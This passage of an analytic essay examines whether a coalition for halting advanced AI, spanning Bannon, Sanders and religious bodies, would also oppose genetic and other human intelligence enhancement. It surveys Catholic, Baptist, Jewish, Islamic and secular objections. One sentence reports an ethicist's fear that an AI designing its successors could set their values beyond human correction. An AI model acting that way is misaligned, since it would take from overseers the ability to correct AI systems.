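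A reader could reasonably conclude that the signatories oppose human enhancement. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, welcomed the Declaration and accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Bernie Sanders, whom The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists among the endorsers, has made a similar accusation from the left. In an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, summarised in Ukrainian in Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), he traced AI executives' ambitions to transhumanism. He objected to creating a new species or joining people to machines, and he quoted Pope Leo XIV's warning that nothing should replace or surpass humanity. The pope was writing about AI, but a critic of enhancement could apply the word "surpass" to children bred for exceptional intelligence.

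The text of the Declaration supports a much narrower interpretation. The institute's papers for the New Orleans meeting, also headed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, attribute the preamble to the institute and describe the signatories as agreeing with the spirit of "the following principles". All 33 principles concern AI systems, the companies that make them or societies' decisions about them. None mentions genes, embryos or brain implants. The closest is a "Right to Grow", which would stop AI companies from stunting children's development. The owner of an embryo-testing company could therefore sign the Declaration without changing how the company operates.

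The guest list also suggests that the preamble is not a pledge against enhancement. Nate Soares, one of the best-known advocates of the two-part plan, is listed in the meeting papers with Malo Bourgon of MIRI and two staff members of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Attending doesn't mean endorsing the meeting's output, but the organisers were at least willing to have him there. More recently, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations. Its programme covers policy, the design of AI systems, cooperation among middle-sized countries, messaging and markets, but not human biology.

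The Declaration doesn't commit its signatories to oppose enhancement, though some of them plainly do. Signing it would be weak evidence that someone would try to block enhancement. When Sanders attacks the alteration of humanity, he has in mind Musk's brain implants and Altman's talk of merging with machines, and Toscano made his charge in a dispute about AI. Brain implants therefore seem more likely than embryo selection to draw this coalition's hostility, because its members already connect implants with AI.

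### Allies who want different kinds of restraint

The coalition's members also disagree about how far to restrain AI. In May 2025, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, wrote an open letter to Trump. They favoured AI tools for medicine and other practical purposes, but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They asked him to consider convening an ethical council. According to TIME, they assured him that they weren't encouraging the United States "to do anything but win the AI race". They wrote that "we must win", but not at any cost.

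Moore signed the Statement five months later, though he may not have changed his mind. A country could try to lead in medical and military AI while refusing to build superintelligence. But the two aims could conflict when it comes to enforcement. Someone who wants America to win a race in AI tools could wholeheartedly support the Statement but find the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues intolerable, because its limits on training and research would also hold back those tools.

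Conservatives were openly divided over AI by the time of the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, gave a speech that equated technology founders with America's Founding Fathers. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller then told him from the floor that the AI industry shared almost no beliefs with national conservatives. Miller had already called AI developers "betrayers of our species" on his own panel. Toscano argued that conservatives should learn from labour unions, which have long experience of confronting new technology. He also attacked the administration's argument that beating China justifies accelerating AI. Bannon, closing the conference, granted that AI might have tremendous benefits but said nobody understood the downside.

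Rachel Bovard, a conservative activist who also spoke there, would be harder to bring into a coalition. Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* reports that she called transhumanism an existential threat to human dignity and compared "genetic optimization and bio enhancement cults" to eugenics. But she also called AI a powerful tool and wanted the United States to stay ahead of its foreign adversaries in developing it, so she rejects enhancement without supporting a general halt. If many conservatives share her views, the plan could draw their opposition over enhancement without gaining their support for a halt.

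The same article shows that a famous person's signature may reveal little about what their associates believe. Its author, Jon Stokes, is a Christian who co-founded an AI company, and he wrote it for the media company of Glenn Beck, who signed both documents. Stokes doesn't believe that superintelligence is coming, and he likens talk of summoning demons to ghost stories around a campfire.

That talk of demons came from Bannon, who has done more than most to bring Trump's supporters into the campaign. He told Stokes that AI was "the central issue of our time" and part of a blasphemous transhumanist project. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme *War Room*, attended the New Orleans meeting and an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. He also helped organise Humans First, which grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety and held town halls around the country. Allen promoted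 the town halls on *War Room*, according to Spitfire News.

Humans First began as an attempt to organise the left and right together. In March 2026, Allen appeared at its meeting in a New York church hall with Jeremy Ornstein, who had made his name in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group hostile to Trump. A month later the group relaunched as a conservative organisation committed to an "America First" AI policy. Its new leader, the Trump ally Amy Kremer, told the Washington Examiner that the joint approach "was a great idea, but in reality, it just wasn't going to work" (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). She said the two sides used different language and worked differently. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a letter from the group asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. This would let development continue as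 long as Trump approved the results.

The disagreement over China may be more damaging, because it affects whether a halt could work. Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating it at home. His position seems to rule out a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which relies on each country inspecting the other. Supporters of a treaty might therefore have to proceed without him or persuade him that inspections are a way to contain China.

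The alliance is still real. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI is the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders are "fighting for the same thing". That is true if the goal is to make AI companies answer to the public, but it becomes less true as proposals become more specific, as a proposal for a halt must be.

### The Future of Life Institute's religious grants

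Some critics believe the institute has bought part of this breadth. *The Missionaries of AI Doom*, published by the Dossier, which is hostile to AI regulation, describes a programme that offers religious projects between $30,000 and $300,000 each to deal with the challenges of a race to build AGI. It lists Buddhist, Nigerian and Muslim–Christian initiatives among the institute's beneficiaries. It also says the institute's representatives distributed the Moore and Rodriguez letter to journalists, which TIME reported too. It concludes that secular campaigners are using the moral credibility of faith groups to promote their own agenda.

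The institute doesn't appear to have answered that article directly, but its staff had already described their aims. In the papers for the New Orleans meeting, Brian Boyd, a moral theologian and the institute's liaison to American faith groups, says he offers congregations information, encouragement and help with joint projects. Will Jones, who leads its religious engagement, is more frank about politics, describing religious communities as "influential avenues for change" that can help build bipartisan momentum.

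Jones's description supports part of the criticism, since the institute does value religious groups partly for their political usefulness. But that doesn't mean the groups' concern is artificial. The Dossier doesn't identify any religious leader who changed position after receiving money, and the Vatican has published its own warnings about AI. Without the money, some of these leaders might have held the same opinions but done less about them.

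Humans First, which began at the Center for AI Safety, has faced a similar accusation because the centre had received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with the effective altruism movement. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had separated from the centre before she joined, and that she had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind Open Philanthropy. Allen dismissed the idea that anyone had recruited or manipulated him, and told NBC News (*MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*) that he had been working on the subject for many years.

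A better reason for caution is that so much depends on one organiser, the Future of Life Institute. It launched the Statement, wrote the Declaration's preamble, ran the September assembly and planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign in five states. It also donates to the publisher of a news outlet that covered the Statement, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* disclosed. Hundreds of organisations have endorsed the Declaration, but it is unclear how many would spend their own money and political influence on a halt if the institute stopped asking. Allen told the New Orleans meeting that nobody could engineer a pro-human movement and that a document could at most inspire one.

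### What has changed in law, and how much breadth a halt needs

No American law yet limits how capable an AI system may be. The institute's previous attempt, a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, was "largely ignored", according to Axios. The more recent campaign has at least given the Sanders–Casar bill a platform at the September assembly, where Sanders promoted it eight days before he introduced it. Individuals who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. As of November, both versions were still in committee, The Standard reported.

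The bill came from a narrower political range than the speakers at the assembly. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) both described it as a proposal from leading progressives. Bannon's allies, who support Trump, asked him to require approval of powerful models before release, but his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing.

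Critics of the AI industry have had more success when they only needed to block a proposal. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. When supporters of federal preemption tried again that autumn, 43 faith leaders wrote to Congress in opposition, and Congress left the measure out of its annual defence bill. State officials in both parties also objected, so religious groups don't deserve all the credit. The campaign defended the states' freedom to regulate AI, which people can support even if they disagree about what the regulation should be, whereas a halt requires them to agree on that.

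P1 can seem doubtful now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, but until at least January 2029 they can't enact the bill over Trump's objection without many Republican votes. Sanders plans to revive the bill, and The Standard reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants her party to put a ban at the top of its agenda on the first day. But opponents in the Senate can insist on 60 votes through a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passed, which would take two-thirds of both chambers to override. After January 2029, one party could enact the bill alone if it held the presidency and both chambers, and either had 60 senators or abolished the filibuster.

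A president might also act without a broad coalition, which may be why Moore, Rodriguez and Humans First addressed their letters to Trump. He could open negotiations with China or tighten controls on chips by himself, but the next president could end the talks or loosen the controls just as easily.

Once enacted, a halt would have to last for decades. The earlier calculation for edited children gave a halt of at least 24 years, from 2027 to 2051, which would span six presidential elections. Opponents trying to repeal it would face some of the obstacles its supporters face now, because both chambers would have to pass the repeal and the president would have to sign it or Congress override a veto. But a hostile president might not need a repeal. Under the House bill, the secretary of the new AI department would adjust the computing threshold every year, so a president could appoint someone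 willing to keep raising it. For the halt to last, voters would have to punish a party for doing that, or both parties would have to leave the halt in place.

P1 is therefore partly right. A halt needs a majority that strongly backs it when it is enacted, and most of the people who might otherwise undo it must then tolerate it for many years. The coalition doesn't have to include every group on the institute's lists. But Democrats can't override Trump's veto without Republicans, and they can't expect to stay in power for 24 years. The Republicans most open to AI restraint seem to be those who listen to evangelical leaders or to Bannon, and hostility to transhumanism is easiest to find among these allies.

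## Religious objections to enhancement and how far they extend to AI

A halt to advanced AI may need the votes of religious bodies' members, and some of these bodies have campaigned for decades against the embryo research that genetic enhancement would build on. P2 is true of a church only if the church both supports a halt and opposes enhancement. The Catholic Church, with about 1.4 billion members, has probably published more on AI and enhancement than any other religious body.

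### Magnifica Humanitas on human limits

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), discusses AI and human enhancement in the same chapter. Leo describes transhumanists as wanting to use biomedicine, devices and algorithms to increase human performance. He says posthumanists go further and want to blend humans with machines, or expect humanity to enter a new evolutionary stage. An attempt to raise intelligence by several standard deviations is transhumanist by his definition, whatever its purpose.

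Leo's main objection is that people who want to perfect or surpass the human being will find it easier to regard some lives as less useful or less worthy, and may then justify "necessary sacrifices" that the most vulnerable would bear. This prediction doesn't fit every attempt at improvement. Schools and vaccines improve people, but they have led few parents to conclude that the uneducated or the sick are worth less. The prediction fits embryo selection better, because parents who rank embryos by predicted intelligence reject the ones with low scores.

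The pope also defends human limits for their own sake. He thinks people learn compassion and meet God through illness, age and failure, and that a life without any suffering would also lack love and desire. He accepts that people should relieve suffering, so he isn't arguing against medicine. He isn't clearly arguing against higher intelligence either, since someone with an IQ of 160 still falls ill, loses friends and dies. His argument is strongest against transhumanists who hope to abolish ageing and death.

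Near the end of the chapter, Leo writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed", a sentence Bernie Sanders quoted. It follows his discussion of transhumanism, so it applies to enhanced humans as well as to machines. But he must mean something other than cognitive performance, because he has already granted that AI systems often surpass human intelligence in speed and computing capacity. He also welcomes technology that relieves suffering and "unlocks new possibilities", as long as people keep the essence of their humanity, which he identifies as the capacity for relationship and love. By that standard, 50 extra IQ points wouldn't take anyone beyond humanity.

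Leo also wants people to change. He writes that Christians have long hoped to become "more than human", but through God's grace, which nobody can engineer. He says humanity is saved by a relationship with God and other people, "not enhanced self-sufficiency". This comes close to directly rejecting a plan in which enhanced people rescue everyone else. An advocate of the plan could answer that it aims to rescue people from one technical danger, and that Catholics can accept such help without expecting it to save souls.

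The chapter condemns an outlook more clearly than it condemns any procedure, and Leo doesn't mention embryo selection or germline editing there. Catholic bioethicists have still read it as a statement about biotechnology. In the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, Joseph Meaney calls transhumanism a form of neo-Gnosticism, after the ancient sects that prized the spirit above the body. He counts bioengineering that radically alters people among the goals of posthumanists. He also lists two other recent church documents that attack transhumanism and posthumanism, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) and *Quo Vadis Humanitas?* (2026). A later pope is unlikely to reverse the church's hostility to transhumanism soon.

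### What Leo means by disarming AI

The pope wants to "disarm" AI, by which he means freeing it from an arms-race mentality in which states and companies compete for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets. He also means ending monopoly control and opening the technology to public debate. He says that disarming AI does not mean rejecting it.

Leo says little in the chapter about pace. He defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" as, at times, responsible care for humanity, but a hospital could adopt AI more slowly while developers kept training larger models at full speed. He also asks for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", which could cover development too. The Associated Press report *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*, carried in The New Indian Express, describes the encyclical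 as calling for robust regulation and a slowdown. That seems fair if a slowdown means the mildest grade of AI restraint. In the chapter, Leo doesn't propose a conditional pause or a prohibition, and he sets no limit on how capable a system may become.

The pope's reasons could lead a Catholic to support a halt or oppose one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would end the race he deplores. But its controls on research and chips would conflict with his wish for universal access to technology, for communities that can make their own choices, and for AI that is "welcoming and accessible". A Catholic could accept the treaty as an emergency measure and still find many objections to it in the encyclical.

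He is also unsatisfied with alignment as a goal, writing that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few." The plan would leave the hardest decisions about AI to a few exceptionally intelligent people, so its advocates would have to explain who would supervise those people.

### Catholic responses to the slowdown calls of September 2026

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other heads of AI companies called for slower development, which gave the Catholic hierarchy an easy opportunity to endorse a slowdown. American bishops quickly responded with other requests. On 16 September they announced a task force on AI and human dignity, according to Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning*, and more than a dozen of them went to Capitol Hill to ask for "meaningful safety guardrails" and laws to protect children online. The Dialog's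 *Pope Leo calls for AI safeguards* gives the Kids Online Safety Act as an example of what they wanted, but that bill would not slow the training of more capable models.

Bishop Oscar Cantú of San José, who leads the task force, told Christian in *'We all have a voice' on AI* that technology is good when it assists people in their work and supports their dignity. He also said he had learned everything he knew about AI in the past five months, so the bishops may not have settled their views. Cantú and three other bishops discussed AI again in a video released by the bishops' conference on 29 November. The Catholic Standard's headline, *'A tool in human hands'*, fits what Cantú had said in September, since someone who thinks of AI as a tool will probably ask first how people use it.

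The pope went a little further than the bishops. In Paris on 25 September, he asked for an ethical foundation for AI and for the protection of the young (Boursorama, *A l'Unesco, le pape appelle à la protection des jeunes*, 2026). Three days later, when journalists on his plane asked about catastrophic risk, he said that people should take the experts' concerns seriously and that the Vatican was looking for ways to ensure AI "does not get to a point where it could destroy humanity" (Angelus News, *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'*). If MIRI is right about the danger, that aim would require prohibiting superintelligence. But the pope mentioned dialogue, study, limits and government regulation as the means, and he called himself relatively optimistic.

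Individual Catholic experts have been readier to endorse slowing down. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University who belongs to a Vatican working group on AI, praised Anthropic in June for urging "a meaningful slowdown or pause". He feared that an AI able to design its successors would choose their values, and that humans might then be unable to change those values, according to The Dialog's *Catholic expert commends Anthropic for global call to slow down AI* (2026). In September he told Christian that the people closest to the technology deserve respect when they warn about it (*Experts*, 2026).

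Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company Longbeard makes a Catholic question-answering service, called the same warnings "reasonable" and "overdue". Two months later he told Clarke (2026), in *The Catholic tech leader facing the brave new A.I. world*, that moving ahead with AI is "absolutely worth the risk". These views may be consistent, since someone can want AI to advance more slowly without wanting it to stop. But he would be unlikely to support a halt lasting decades, and his case shows that endorsing "slowing down" may commit someone to little.

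### Three Catholic objections to enhancement

Catholics look to the Vatican's doctrinal office for rulings on particular procedures, and it has raised three different objections to enhancement. People often treat these as one objection, but a method can avoid one and still be open to the others.

One objection is to destroying embryos. The Vatican's *Donum Vitae* (1987) teaches that a human being must be treated as a person from conception. *Dignitas Personae* (2008) applies this to the testing of IVF embryos, which it describes as selection followed by destruction and therefore a form of abortion. On this view, the reason for the test makes no difference, so discarding an embryo over its dementia risk is as wrong as discarding one over a low intelligence score.

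A second objection is to replacing procreation with manufacture. *Donum Vitae* condemns IVF even in what it calls the simple case, where a married couple use their own eggs and sperm and no embryo dies, on the grounds that a child should come from the parents' sexual union and not from a technical process that other people control. The office hasn't softened its position since, and *Dignitas Infinita* (2024) says in a passage against surrogacy that a child has a right to a "fully human (and not artificially induced) origin".

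The remaining objection is to exceeding human limits. *Dignitas Personae* objects to using genetic engineering to improve the gene pool. Some of its reasons are theological, such as the complaint that people who try to create a new type of human being are taking the Creator's place. Others would make sense to an atheist. It argues that engineers would favour whatever qualities their own culture admired, that people without them would be stigmatised, and that any judgement about which changes were improvements would be arbitrary.

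*Donum Vitae* also addresses non-therapeutic attempts to influence genetic inheritance, which aim to produce people "selected according to sex or other predetermined qualities". It rules that "possible beneficial consequences for future humanity" cannot justify them. Advocates of the two-part plan therefore can't expect to win the Vatican's support, even if they convince it that enhanced children would prevent extinction.

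### Which objections apply to which methods

The first two objections apply fully to embryo selection as clinics practise it. Clinics discard the embryos that parents don't choose, or freeze them indefinitely. A couple could avoid this by eventually transferring every embryo, starting with the highest-scoring one, but they would still have used IVF. The objection to exceeding limits is much weaker here, because the parents might have produced the child's genome naturally and the expected gain is only a few IQ points. Neither is true of iterated meiotic selection, so the objection would be strong again there.

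Germline editing need not destroy embryos. If a clinic could create one embryo, edit it safely and transfer it, the objection to destroying embryos would disappear, though researchers would almost certainly have destroyed many while perfecting the technique. The objection to IVF would remain. *Dignitas Personae* rejects germline therapy "in its current state" because of the risk to descendants and because it depends on IVF, and better science would remove only the risk.

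A method that avoids IVF is conceivable. In *Communion and Stewardship* (2004), the International Theological Commission, which advises the doctrinal office, wrote that germline engineering for therapy would be acceptable in itself if it could be done without disproportionate risks, embryo deaths or artificial reproduction. It suggested treating the stem cells that produce a man's sperm, so that he could father healthy children by intercourse. Nobody has yet had a child this way. If it became safe, a man might be able to replace a high-risk version of the APOE gene, sparing his children the added risk of Alzheimer's disease, without violating Catholic teaching. If he used the same method to make them more intelligent, he would still be choosing their qualities in advance, and the commission opposed genetic enhancement as strongly as the doctrinal office does. So the distinction between treatment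 and enhancement decides the question for Catholics only once a method has overcome the other two objections.

Somatic enhancement of a consenting adult involves no embryo and no conception. *Dignitas Personae* approves of somatic gene therapy in principle, for strictly therapeutic purposes and with the patient's consent. It objects to enhancement mainly because it would alter the gene pool, which a change that nobody inherits would not do. In a 1983 speech to the World Medical Association, Pope John Paul II set conditions for genetic intervention beyond strict therapy instead of rejecting it. Such intervention must not interfere with procreation, alter the genetic inheritance or create groups so different that some end up on the margins of society.

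A drug that sharpened an adult's memory could meet those conditions. Brain implants that made a few thousand engineers far more intelligent than everyone else might fail the last one. Leo's encyclical adds a test of motive. He says the key issue is the vision behind a technology rather than its use. A surgeon who takes a drug to concentrate through a long operation probably passes this test, while someone who takes it out of contempt for ordinary human limits doesn't.

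| Method | Destroying embryos | Replacing procreation with manufacture | Exceeding human limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection for intelligence | Applies, unless the parents eventually transfer every embryo | Applies | Weak for a few IQ points, strong for iterated selection |
| Editing a single IVF embryo that survives | Does not apply to the procedure, though it may apply to the research behind it | Applies | Applies to enhancement but not to preventing disease |
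| Editing a man's sperm-producing cells before natural conception | Does not apply to the procedure | Conception stays natural, but a father who seeks enhancement still chooses the child's qualities | Applies to enhancement but not to preventing disease |
| Somatic enhancement of a consenting adult | Does not apply, unless developers used embryos | Does not apply | Depends on the size of the change, its social effects and its motive |

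### Southern Baptists, evangelicals and Latter-day Saints

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, shares the first Catholic objection but only part of the second. In a 2024 resolution, its delegates affirmed the dignity of frozen embryos and criticised the IVF industry for destroying embryos and for "genetic sorting" by fitness and parental preference. They did not condemn IVF altogether, but asked couples to use only reproductive technologies that respect embryos and to be especially careful about how many they create. A Southern Baptist couple might therefore create two embryos and transfer both, which the Vatican would forbid.

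The same resolution asks Southern Baptists to press the government to restrain practices that violate the dignity of embryos, which amounts to asking it to block at least those practices in which embryos die. Southern Baptists have also objected to exceeding human limits. In 2006, the convention passed a resolution against technologies that would alter the human species. In a 2019 statement of principles on AI, its public policy arm and other evangelical signatories rejected the use of medical AI as "a means of improving, changing, or completing human beings".

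The convention has been much milder on AI itself. In a 2023 resolution, it asked leaders in government and industry to develop, regulate and use AI with care and to keep human dignity central. It also urged Christians to help shape the technology, which could include working at an AI company.

The National Association of Evangelicals, which represents many smaller denominations, has made a broader case for limits. Its policy statement *For the Health of the Nation* (2004) says that Genesis treats attempts to transcend human limits as rebellion against God, and asks Christians to warn against dissatisfaction with those limits in politics. A strict reading would count against brain implants as well as edited embryos. But the association has long had many other priorities, including religious freedom, poverty and human rights, and warning against something falls short of demanding a ban. Its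 president, Walter Kim, signed the Statement on Superintelligence only in his own name.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints is the most permissive of these Christian bodies. Its handbook accepts IVF for married couples, discourages donated eggs and sperm, and leaves the final decision to the couple. During the 2001 American debate over embryonic stem cells, its leaders took no position and said this shouldn't be interpreted as support or opposition. In 2024 they published principles for the church's own use of AI, including privacy and accountability. The church doesn't appear to have taken a position on raising human intelligence or on halting AI. Some members founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006 because they think enhancement fits their faith's hope of becoming more like God, but the church hasn't endorsed that view.

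### Jewish and Islamic authorities

Judaism has no central authority, but many rabbis give an embryo outside the womb a much lower status than a fetus. In 2001 the two main organisations of American Modern Orthodoxy, the Orthodox Union and the Rabbinical Council of America, supported research on embryonic stem cells from surplus IVF embryos. They argued that an isolated fertilised egg doesn't have the full status of a person and that healing the sick is a way of valuing life. IVF is widely accepted among Jews, and Israel funds it generously. So the first two Catholic objections have little force for many religious Jews.

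The third is harder to judge. Rabbis who allow embryo testing usually appeal to the duty to heal, which doesn't obviously extend to making a healthy child cleverer. But Jewish writers also often describe people as God's partners in completing an unfinished creation, so they may object less to improvement itself. Rabbis would probably disagree about whether to permit selection for intelligence, and neither side's rulings would bind the other.

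Most Islamic authorities allow IVF for a married couple who use their own eggs and sperm. In 1990 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists from Muslim countries, advised clinics to avoid creating surplus embryos, but ruled that any surplus embryos should be left without medical care until they die naturally. Catholic bishops would object to that, but many Muslim jurists believe full personhood begins at ensoulment, which they traditionally place 120 days after conception.

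Muslim jurists are stricter about altering people. The Qur'an describes Satan vowing to make humans change God's creation, and opponents of genetic modification often cite the verse. In 1998 the Islamic Fiqh Council in Mecca allowed genetic engineering to prevent or treat disease but forbade interfering with genes in the name of improving the human race. That would rule out germline editing for intelligence even if no embryo died. Choosing among embryos doesn't alter genes, so the ruling may not cover it. But in 2007 the same council forbade parents to choose a child's sex except to avoid a hereditary disease, and jurists who agree with that ruling would probably also disapprove of choosing embryos for intelligence.

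Neither Judaism nor Islam has a recognised body that could commit its followers to supporting a halt to advanced AI. In 2019 the Conservative Jewish movement's law committee approved a ruling by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on AI, which dealt with questions such as who is responsible for what a machine does. In January 2023 Jewish and Muslim representatives joined the Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics, whose principles include transparency, inclusion and reliability. A company can sign it without slowing its AI development, and Microsoft and IBM had signed it three years earlier.

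### Which bodies would block enhancement

The Catholic bishops would try to block any enhancement method that destroys embryos. *Donum Vitae*, issued by the Vatican's doctrinal office, says civil law must sometimes tolerate things it can't forbid without causing a greater evil. But it doesn't allow the law to tolerate violations of a person's basic rights, and it says the law "must expressly forbid" the destruction of embryos. An adult who took a memory drug would violate nobody's rights, so Catholic lawmakers could disapprove of the drug and still leave it legal.

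The bishops have acted on this teaching. In 2004 the Italian parliament banned embryo testing, limited IVF patients to three embryos and required doctors to transfer all of them. When opponents of the law forced a referendum the next year, Cardinal Camillo Ruini, who led the Italian bishops, urged Catholics to stay at home. Turnout was about 26%, short of the 50% that Italian law requires, so the restrictions survived. Many non-voters may just have been indifferent, but their abstention also helped the bishops' side. Italian courts later struck down much of the law, including the ban on testing for couples at risk of passing on serious genetic disease.

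American bishops have had less success with IVF. In 2024 they urged senators to reject a bill that would have created a federal right to it, and the bill failed, mainly because of Republican votes. But after almost four decades of Catholic condemnation, clinics still legally create and discard embryos in nearly every state. The bishops and the Southern Baptists would need new laws to stop embryo selection, and most politicians don't want to vote for them, whereas they can stop germline editing by helping to defend the rider that Congress already renews each year. Their opposition therefore threatens the plan most on germline editing, where existing law already favors them and the plan most needs the law to change.

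The other bodies would probably do less. Evangelicals outside the Southern Baptist Convention may well join campaigns against embryo destruction or germline editing, but their main association hasn't made enhancement a priority. Orthodox Jewish organisations have little reason to seek laws against embryo selection, even if some rabbis tell their own followers to avoid it. Muslim jurists would oppose germline enhancement, and would have most effect in countries where their rulings influence legislation. The Latter-day Saint leadership might stay out of the dispute, as it did over stem cells.

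So P2 is only half true of the bodies that object most strongly to enhancement. The Catholic hierarchy and the Southern Baptist Convention oppose the main genetic routes to enhancement but have asked for AI policies that fall well short of a halt. The religious support for a halt comes largely from individuals such as Kim, Moore and Benanti. Leaving the churches out of the coalition wouldn't help the plan, because they would oppose destroying embryos anyway. They would find it easiest to tolerate somatic enhancement of adults, from which Benson-Tilsen expects less than half of the gain he wants.

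## Secular objections to enhancement on the right and the left

Some people who see nothing wrong with discarding an embryo still object to choosing one for its likely intelligence. They worry about what enhancement would do to parents, equality or human nature, and their arguments don't rely on church teaching. If a halt also needs their support, P2 is a bigger problem for the plan than it would be with church opposition alone.

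### Four arguments against enhancement

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, opposes enhancement in "The Case against Perfection", a 2004 Atlantic essay that he later expanded into a book. People don't wholly earn their talents, and parents don't choose their children's. Sandel thinks that recognising talent as a gift keeps parents humble, spares them unlimited responsibility for how a child turns out, and gives lucky people a reason to share with unlucky ones. He argues that if parents designed their children, they would come to see talent as somebody's achievement, and these attitudes would weaken. He accepts medicine because he thinks it lets a child's natural capacities flourish.

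The philosopher Frances Kamm replied in 2005 that before a child exists there is nobody to accept or reject. Parents can hope for particular traits at that stage and still love the child they have. She also doubted that people who seek enhancement want mastery for its own sake, since they usually want some further good such as health or understanding. Sandel's prediction about sharing could be wrong. Many countries already pay for smokers' cancer treatment, although smokers partly bring the disease on themselves.

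The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), was more concerned with the child. He argued that free and equal people must each be able to see themselves as the author of their own life. Children can dispute their upbringing and reject much of it as adults, but a designed person would have to live with somebody else's irrevocable decision about their genome, and could never make such a decision about the designer. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, because doctors can assume that the future patient would agree. *Playing God* (Simons, 2022) groups him with Sandel because both care less about consequences for health than about values such as autonomy and humility.

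Critics of Habermas point out that nobody chooses their own genes, and that parents make other irrevocable decisions, such as their child's first language. Intelligence also helps with almost any life plan, including one the parents would hate. His argument therefore seems stronger against selecting for musical talent than against selecting for intelligence. But the two-part plan strengthens his argument, because its supporters want these children partly in the hope that they will solve a particular problem. Even if supporters promised that nobody would have to work on AI, the children would still know that many people had wanted them to exist partly for that purpose.

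Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on something all humans share, which he called Factor X. He identified it as the whole combination of reason, emotion and moral choice typical of humans, so he feared that biotechnology might alter it and leave some people with a claim to higher status. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, also defended human nature but put more trust in intuition. In a 1997 essay against cloning, he suggested that repugnance can express a wisdom people can't fully put into words.

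The obvious reply to Fukuyama is that people already differ greatly in intelligence and still have equal rights. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding didn't make him lord of other people. Jefferson owned slaves, which shows how easily someone can state this principle and ignore it. If Factor X is the whole combination, an extra 15 IQ points wouldn't remove it. It is harder to be confident that this holds for people seven standard deviations above average. As for repugnance, many people once felt it towards IVF and interracial marriage.

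On the left, the most common objection concerns eugenics and inequality. The Center for Genetics and Society, a progressive group that campaigns against heritable editing, expects rich parents to buy enhancements first and their children to pass on the advantage. Parents competing for the same schools and jobs might also want similar traits, so a market could achieve what eugenic laws once sought by force. Disability-rights scholars such as Adrienne Asch objected that prenatal selection lets one trait stand for a whole person. On the right, Brown (2025), in *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies*, predicts that screening would undermine social support and research funding for diseases that parents could have screened out. Rahim (2024), in *Designer Babies*, warns that if clinics could select for a child's well-being, parents might justify choosing by sex or race on the grounds that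 prejudice makes people's lives worse.

Defenders of enhancement answer that the old eugenics was wrong mainly because it was coercive. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, whereas a couple choosing an embryo forces nobody. Inequality could be a reason to subsidise enhancement, as governments subsidise schools. Defenders reply to Asch that a woman who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida doesn't insult people who have it. That comparison works better for editing, which changes an embryo, than for selection, which rejects one.

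### The reversal test

Several of these arguments predict bad consequences. Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect in *The Reversal Test* that such predictions often reflect status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers asked both groups to choose among the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2% chose the service they already had, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with less reliable service, 58.3% chose their own and 5.8% chose the other group's.

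Bostrom and Ord would test for this bias by asking anyone who opposes raising intelligence whether it would be good to lower it. Most people would say no. Anyone who opposes both changes believes that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Few levels can be optimal in this sense. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans happened to be at one, so anyone who believes they are should explain why.

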